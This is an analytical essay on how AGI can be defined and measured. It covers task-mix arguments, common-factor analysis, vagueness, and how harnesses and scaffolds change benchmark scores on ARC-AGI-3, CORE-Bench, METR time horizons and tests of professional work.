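The agent must reach the passing score $\theta$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from the mix, where $\delta$ is the share of failures that the definition allows.

The main theorem is that the same agent, with the same scoring and budget, can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Suppose the definition tolerates 10% failures. A system passes 96% of ordinary desk tasks but only 60% of tasks that depend on months of experience in a job. If the second group makes up a share $w$ of the mix, the overall pass rate is

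$$0.96(1 - w) + 0.60\,w = 0.96 - 0.36\,w$$

The same system has enough breadth if $w$ is a tenth, which gives a rate of 92.4%, but not if $w$ is a quarter, which gives a rate of 87%.

The theorem assumes that AGI means good performance over a mix of tasks, that nobody has fixed the mix in advance, and that the agent does better at some tasks than at others. Majumdar proves it with two extreme mixes, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. A single task is not a reasonable test of generality. (The proof also does not check every condition, since a high score on one task does not show that earlier practice helped.) So the theorem shows that *some* mixes lead to opposite verdicts, but not that reasonable ones do. If the system in the example passed 95% of both groups, every mix of the two would lead to the same verdict. The choice of tasks therefore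 matters most for jagged systems, and less as their weak areas improve.

Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict, but this overstates the underlying theorem, which requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. A smaller change is enough for a system already near the limit, but it must still be large enough to push the system past that limit. If a system fails 4% of tasks and the definition tolerates 10%, more than 6.25% of the mix would have to shift to tasks that the system always fails.

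Majumdar also argues in the paper that no program can read the code of any given agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which covers programs that may run for ever. Majumdar's agents have time limits, so a tester with a fixed, finite list of tasks can run an agent and score it. The result therefore does not show that AGI could go undetected by every test.

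The central idea holds despite these problems. Even Legg and Hutter's "universal" measure needs a mix of tasks, which its weights provide. But a relative measure can still give a definite answer, just as a passenger walking through a train has one definite speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Once someone specifies the tasks, the scoring and the budget, a system either qualifies or it doesn't. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors", but this applies only to predictions that leave those details out.

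### A common factor in the scores

The choice of tasks would matter less if all abilities rose together, because nearly any mix would then rank systems in the same order. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tested this with a method from research on human intelligence, where a single *common factor*, a weighted combination of the test scores, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people. He treated models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

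Krakauer found a stronger common factor among models. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, it accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. Part of this came from newer models being better at everything. When he removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Among models released close together, the factor accounted for 92% of the differences for seven from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% for seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to companies building more specialised models.

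The decline is suggestive, but it rests on two groups of seven, and a later figure of 64% comes from only four models and four benchmarks. A check against randomly shuffled scores did not confirm a second factor in any group large enough to test. Krakauer also found that, after subtracting the common factor, strength on one benchmark tended to go with weakness on another, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is poor evidence of real trade-offs, because when five benchmarks count almost equally towards the common factor, what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. That alone pushes the average correlation towards $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$.

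A common factor also measures how scores vary together, not how high they are. Scores from a group of very weak models could fit a common factor perfectly, and in Krakauer's data the factor weakened while average scores rose from 59% to 80%. The factor therefore cannot show that a model has become AGI, but it does show that a single scale of ability described the models of 2023 well and those of late 2024 less well. Krakauer, like Burnell and colleagues, would judge a model together with its tools. In Majumdar's terms, people who disagree about whether to include tools are using different budgets.

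### When the facts do not decide

Under *supervaluationism*, a philosophical approach to vague words, a system is definitely AGI if it meets every reasonable definition, definitely not AGI if it meets none, and indeterminate otherwise. For example, imagine an AI office assistant about which all the facts are known. It takes on tasks in any subject from written instructions and can do 95% of the cognitive tasks that people do. It outperforms people at about a third of paid work. It needs ten times as much practice as a person to learn an unfamiliar game, forgets anything not in its notes, and has no body.

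The table compares this assistant with Deep Blue and with an imaginary robot that equals or beats people at everything, including housework. The last definition is the "coffee test", which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Scientific American says people often attribute it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

| Definition | Deep Blue | Assistant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
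| Takes on an open-ended range of tasks from instructions (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can do almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matches an educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | No | No | Yes |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | Yes |
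| Makes coffee in a stranger's home | No | No | Yes |
| **Result** | **Definitely not AGI** | **Indeterminate** | **Definitely AGI** |

Whether the claim that AGI has "arrived unnoticed" is true of the assistant depends on what "unnoticed" means. It could mean that AGI exists but most people do not accept that it does. If most people do refuse to call the assistant AGI, the claim is then true on the first two definitions and false on the other four, so it is indeterminate even though nobody is missing any fact about the assistant. "Unnoticed" could also mean that people are missing a fact, such as a hidden ability or a secret model. In that sense the claim is false on all six definitions, because wherever the assistant qualifies as AGI, everyone can see that it does.

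The approach also explains how AGI could arrive without a definite arrival date. If systems met the easiest reasonable definition in 2023, a stricter one in 2027 and the strictest in 2031, AGI would definitely exist by the end of 2031, but no single year would definitely be the one in which it arrived. Altman said something similar on the Big Technology Podcast, suggesting that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

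For a real system, the result depends on which definitions count as reasonable. GPT-6 Astra meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but nobody has shown that it meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and the fact that it struggles to retain what it learns suggests that it would not. If both definitions are reasonable, it is indeterminate whether Astra is AGI. Someone who rejects the first as too easy may conclude that Astra is definitely not AGI, or that it definitely is if they instead reject the second as too strict. Most researchers would exclude the coffee test because they no longer include physical skill in AGI. "Reasonable" is also vague, so a system can be a borderline case of indeterminacy.

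### Clear cases and chosen lines

A word can be useful without an exact boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Chen and colleagues reason the same way when they say that general intelligence has no bright line. This is a good reply to the argument that no system could ever be AGI because AGI has no exact boundary. The robot in the table, for example, would be AGI by any of the six standards.

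The reply works less well for systems like the assistant, because AGI is ambiguous as well as vague. People agree that baldness depends on hair and disagree only about how much. Definitions of AGI use different measures, including memory, speed of learning and economic performance, so no cutoff on a single scale would reconcile them. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. People can avoid much of the confusion by saying which sense they mean.

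Laws, contracts and forecasts still need lines, and people can draw them even where no natural boundary exists. A voting law needs a minimum age, even though nobody matures overnight on their eighteenth birthday. Such a line should suit its purpose, which often calls for a criterion other than AGI. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat writes that Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI clause in their agreement with a fixed date in 2032 when they rewrote it in April 2026. Hermes reports that OpenAI limited early access to Astra's most advanced abilities because it rated the model's hacking skills "critical", a decision that did not depend on whether Astra was general.

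Forecasters can also choose a specific test. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the prediction site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity". It depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so it can have a definite answer and a date.

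## How much a scaffold changes what a model can do

A test score depends on both the model and the prompt, settings and software that the testers gave it. To judge whether a latent AGI already exists, we need to know how much a score can rise when the model stays the same and only the rest changes. Several groups have measured this, and in some cases the same model went from failing most of a test to passing nearly all of it.

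### Gains from a prompt

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before a model's answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of an early OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The network itself had not changed. A language model produces text piece by piece, so writing down intermediate results let it use them in later steps. A tester who asked only for answers would have concluded that the model could hardly solve word problems.

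In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from published results rather than new experiments. The gains also depend on the task, so a technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with translation.

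Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being prompted to, so this ability is no longer hidden. The best evidence from 2026 concerns memory instead.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 135 small games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the aim. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan routes on which ghosts hold switches open. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

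The score depends on the number of moves. For one level it is

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of moves the AI took and $h$ is the median number among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number, so in a game with five levels an AI that matched people on the first four and failed the last would get 10/15, or about 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

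Only moves in the game count towards $a$. Between moves, a system may reason, calculate or run programs for any amount of time without lowering its score. ARC Prize counts moves because each one represents experience of the game, and it wanted to measure how much experience a system needs in order to learn.

### Reasoning lost between moves

In the spring of 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the failures to the models. The models would detect that a key rotated an object without working out what the rotation was for, mistake a new game for Tetris or Frogger, or finish a level without identifying why they had won.

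OpenAI's researchers found another cause in July. They were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every move, ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

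The researchers then turned on two settings: retained reasoning, which kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction, which summarised a long record instead of dropping its oldest part. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Human scores are this low because the scale divides the median finisher's move count by each player's and squares the result. Someone who finished every level but took 44% more moves than the median finisher would score 48%.

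OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it sells the programming interface (API) that offers both settings. But ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they "are available to all API users" and testers report the settings and the cost.

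Even with its memory restored, Sol did worse than the average human tester, so ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis could still be right. But the finding shows that the spring scores couldn't confirm it, because a model that fails to learn may make the same moves as one whose harness keeps deleting what it has learned.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on its 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps from the public. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

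| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
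| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two scores that newspapers quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter added 35.9 to 80.5 points. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored much lower at low effort than at none. ARC Prize runs each test once, so chance may explain part of that result, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between the Standard harness and the adapter that appears in all six rows.

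The adapter cost less in every row of the table. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, including those from the public games, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. But at maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

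Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize obtained those scores in different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. At maximum effort in the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points, and moving Astra to the adapter added another 36. Measured in that order, the better model accounts for more of the rise than the better scaffold. The order might matter, because retained reasoning had already tripled Sol's score on the public games. Sol's score in the adapter on the same hidden games would show whether it does.

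### Harnesses in which the model writes code

Fox and colleagues' harness, PRO-LONG, records every board, move and result in a log file for a coding agent. Unlike a summary, the log keeps every detail that might matter later, and the agent can search it by writing programs, even when it is very long.

On the public games, adding the log to a coding agent raised the scores of leading models by an average of 18 points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%, compared with 0.5% under ARC Prize's official conditions in March. The March test used the hidden games, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Most of the gain came from access to the whole log, and extra tools for taking notes added little. The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game in which one attempt can take more than 10,000 moves. Scores there were up to 2.2 times those of the agent without the log.

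When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with the actual board. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a way to run code nor a scratch pad. That is a reason not to compare the score with theirs, but a weaker reason to deny the system credit, because Astra wrote the tools itself. The human programmers supplied only a log and a place to run code.

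Other teams got a similar jump from Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its official score as 30.16%. NVIDIA reports 100% on the public games with AVO, an agent its engineers had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison with the official score, since the effort settings and much else differed. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness, based on PRO-LONG, in which the same model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

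Both teams also used the public games, which anyone can study in advance. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on those games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Whichever is right, a perfect public score is weaker evidence than Astra's score on games the public has never seen.

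### Later scores and ARC Prize's verdict

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, leaving these models little or no room to improve on the test. Others remained far behind, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. The list does not give the harness used for each score. GPT-6's 99.95% must have come from the adapter, since the model never passed 62.7% without it, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used the adapter. The harness for the Google and Anthropic models is unclear, so readers can't tell how much of the rise since July came from better models.

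ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason for declining is that the games are narrow. They have a fixed format, definite goals and rules that never vary, whereas much of the world has none of these. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

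This reason is sound, because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and its games sample few of them. Faisal also reports that the team Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's contest on these games with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. A team can evidently build software for the contest that learns many unfamiliar games without first building a system that can do most human work.

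ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. This is harder to defend as a condition for AGI, because the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and nobody would judge a person's intelligence by erasing those thoughts after every move. ARC Prize also intends the harness for ranking models from different companies, and a shared minimal interface is still useful for that.

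### When a scaffold reverses a ranking

CORE-Bench is further from games. An agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, installs the necessary software, runs the analysis and answers questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes what happened when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code:

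| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 scores higher than Opus 4.5, but with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 leads by 36 points. Running the whole test on Opus 4.5 also cost less with Claude Code, at $87 instead of $169 with CORE-Agent, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The team is unsure why Opus 4.5 does so much better with Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

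Grading errors also hid part of Opus 4.5's ability. Carlini noticed some of them, such as a correct result that failed because of a tiny difference in rounding. The score rose from 78% to 95% after the team graded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible. Few of these errors had mattered when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. The team had written its grading rules for the solutions it expected, and a more capable agent found other correct ones.

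By contrast, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no statistically significant difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). One of those scaffolds simply lets the model act, look at the result and repeat. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat this simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as large a token budget in Claude Code barely changed its result.

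Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one test and made no measurable difference on another. At least part of this comes from the scaffolds it was compared with. METR's loop already gave the model what it needed, while CORE-Agent may have lowered its score with instructions meant for weaker models. ARC Prize's first harness similarly deleted reasoning that Sol had learned in training to rely on. These large gains seem to have come more from removing an obstacle than from adding clever software. If that is the usual pattern, a hidden ability is most likely where testers run a model in a way its developers never intended, and much less likely where several reasonable scaffolds already produce similar scores.

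### What a best score proves

Let $A(m, s)$ be the average score that model $m$ would get in scaffold $s$ if someone could repeat the test indefinitely. The model's full ability on the test is its score in the best scaffold from the set $S$ of all permissible ones, but testers can try only a smaller set $T$. It follows that

$$\max_{s \in T} A(m, s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} A(m, s)$$

The best score so far is therefore a *lower bound* on what the model can do. A model that succeeds in one scaffold has shown the ability, even if it fails in others. Sol's official score on the public games, for example, was 13.3%, and OpenAI raised it to 38.3% by changing two settings.

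The inequality allows for a system failing because it lacks the ability. A pocket calculator, for example, can't write a sonnet in any scaffold. Repeated failure in widely different scaffolds is evidence of inability, though no number of failures can prove it.

The bound holds for long-run averages, but testers see scores from a few runs, which luck can raise or lower. Picking the scaffold with the highest observed score therefore biases the result upward, and that score can even exceed the model's true ability. Suppose ten scaffolds each have a true average of 60%, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten observed scores will be about 68% on average. The extra 8 points are luck, and they will disappear when someone tests the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

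Keeping the best of several runs creates the same bias. If an agent wins a game half the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time. Fox and colleagues found large differences between runs for most models, and they report the average score separately from the best. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every public game, reran those that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each. They disclose this and fixed the rule in advance, but a user whose task has no official score would not know which attempts to rerun. Selection matters little for Astra, because all six adapter scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so quoting the highest overstates its performance by about three points at most.

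### One scaffold for every task

People who believe in a latent AGI often argue task by task: a model fails at bookkeeping in one scaffold, succeeds in another, and so could do bookkeeping all along. Repeating this for every kind of work would show that each task has a scaffold that works. AGI requires something stronger, namely one system that works for all the tasks. Imagine two scaffolds for the same model, with scores in two fields:

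| | Programming | Customer service | Weaker field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Scaffold B | 40 | 85 | 40 |
| Whichever is better in each field | 90 | 85 | 85 |

If somebody may switch scaffolds between fields, the model never scores below 85. With a single scaffold, the best available choice is B, and the weaker field gets 40. Writing $d$ for the field,

$$\max_s \min_d A(s, d) = 40 \;<\; \min_d \max_s A(s, d) = 85$$

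Whatever the scores, choosing the best-scoring scaffold for each field instead of using one scaffold for all of them can make a model look more general but never less.

While designing its benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

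Switching scaffolds is legitimate if the system does it. Software that reads a request and chooses between A and B is a single scaffold containing both. If it always chooses correctly, it scores 85. If it chooses wrongly one time in ten, its customer service score falls to $0.9 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 30 = 79.5$, which is still far above 40. But when an engineer picks the scaffold for a task, the engineer has done part of the work, and it may be the part that requires general intelligence.

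Some evidence suggests that one scaffold can work in different fields. NVIDIA used the same underlying agent for chip programs and games, changing only the tools and feedback each task supplied, and PRO-LONG helped in both ARC-AGI-3 and NetHack. These results are encouraging but narrow. All of these tasks give an agent quick, unambiguous feedback, which a manager or a social worker rarely gets.

### Rules for crediting a scaffold

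Five rules follow for deciding when a high score in a scaffold counts as the system's own ability.

1. The scaffold contains no knowledge of the particular task. Chollet's distinction is a good guide: memory settings that any customer can use are acceptable, and strategies for the test are not. The harness that replays human moves breaks this rule completely.
2. Nobody rescues the system during the run. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check on the work as it proceeds, which a fully automatic test does not allow. ARC Prize may return or reject a submission to its Verified Leaderboard that needs manual troubleshooting to run.
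3. One scaffold, with the same settings, serves for every task. If the system switches between methods, it makes the choice itself.
4. The testers state the cost. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own results on the public games, one harness scored 99.0% for $400 and another 38.1% for $18,000. Many repeated attempts can also hide inside a score, and the bill makes them visible.
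5. The tasks are new to the model and to the people who built the scaffold. ARC Prize once saw Google's Gemini 3 use the number code for colours from its older puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. The model had probably met those puzzles in training.

Astra's adapter scores do well by these rules. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features, the harness was the same for all 55 games, ARC Prize published the costs, and the public had never seen the games. ARC Prize has to send the games to the companies whose models it tests, though, so it can't rule out a leak. The scores justify crediting the system with learning unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, or more so. Under the third rule, that credit applies only to games until someone tests the same system, with the same settings, on other kinds of work.

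## What current systems achieve across human work

OpenAI and outside testers have tried GPT-6 Astra on many kinds of work besides games, but rarely with the same settings. AGI Society collected the results in September 2026, after two prominent claims that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman had said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition or a test, so the Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed.

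### Astra and the proposed tests of general intelligence

The proposals have little in common. Besides Turing's conversation game and the coffee test, they include the Lovelace Test and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design. The Employment Test measures whether machines can do the jobs people do for a living. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society also lists benchmarks for driving, robots and automated laboratory science. None of these tests is generally accepted.

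Astra has taken only some of these tests, and for the Turing and Lovelace tests the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Most of Astra's results are benchmark scores, and many are hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but hardly any single person could answer half of them. It scored higher, 72.6%, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but an experienced office worker might do much better.

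The Society warned about the Navier–Stokes proof that one system's achievement cannot count for another. The warning also applies to a self-driving car and a program that predicts protein structures, since neither can do the other's work. Software that sent each request to the right system would combine the two into a single candidate for AGI, but someone would still have to test the combined system as a whole.

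### Tests of professional work

OpenAI's definition of AGI calls for evidence about economically valuable work, and several benchmarks now take their tasks from such work.

| Test | What the system has to do | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in 55 subfields | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% or 69%, depending on the version |
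| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | None for GPT-6 Astra at its launch |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% |

Dawn Song's team at Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 industry experts. Its 1,490 tasks follow the US government's classification of occupations. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that in June 2026 the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 26.2% of the tasks, and that the average on the hardest tasks was 2.6%. Scores exceeded 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture but stayed below 30% in visual media and education. Three months later, OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra, more than twice the June record, although the two setups may have differed.

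OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task nearly halved, but the failure rate fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% for Sol to 27.4% for Astra. The extra speed is less useful if a person has to check every result to find the failures.

A model's score can depend heavily on the version of a test, as it does on AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier. OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, got 69% with its own implementation. That 28-point difference is larger than the 9 points between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60% on Artificial Analysis's version.

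GDPval is the closest of these tests to OpenAI's definition, because it covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch announcement gave no GDPval score for Astra. In the published results, Astra was therefore left largely untested against that definition.

Even a high benchmark score would not show that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing and written it down, whereas in an ordinary job a good part of the work is finding out what the client or boss wants.

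### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept an AI system's finished work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 real projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 25 hours each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they find the AI's work at least as good.

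The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new result, which predates Astra, to July 2026 and gives it as 16.1%.

Poor elicitation probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The testers ran each model in its own company's coding agent, let it use a screen and mouse, and installed more than 30 professional programs. They allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

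One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the claws holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

An automated judge often misses faults like these because finding them requires opening the files in the right software and inspecting them. The Center calibrated such a judge on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. A business that relied on AI to check its agents' work could therefore think they succeeded more than twice as often as they did.

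A system would match professionals at a score nearer 50% than 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did every project and the judges were unbiased, that freelancer's work would be at least as good as the original about half the time, or somewhat more often if ties were common. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, still well below that level and even further from outperforming people at *most* such work. But the best score had risen sixfold in nine months, so this result is much better evidence about July's models than about December's.

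### Time horizons and reliability

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

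The horizon shrinks sharply when users want more reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The shape of the curve explains why:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

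$$T_{80} = T_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ were 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of only about 0.58, which makes the curve very flat. The chance of success is still 40% on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, but it reaches 80% only when the task is less than a tenth as long as that horizon.

A flat curve means that length is a weak guide to which tasks a model will fail. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. The actual drop is more than three times as large, because the model fails at some short tasks and completes some long ones. METR found that over repeated runs GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of about that length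 and always failed at another third.

Figures for newer models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to give a precise estimate, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Huxiu attributes two horizons, 12 hours and 70 minutes, to GPT-6 Astra, but both probably belong to Opus 4.6, since the 12-hour figure matches METR's estimate for that model.

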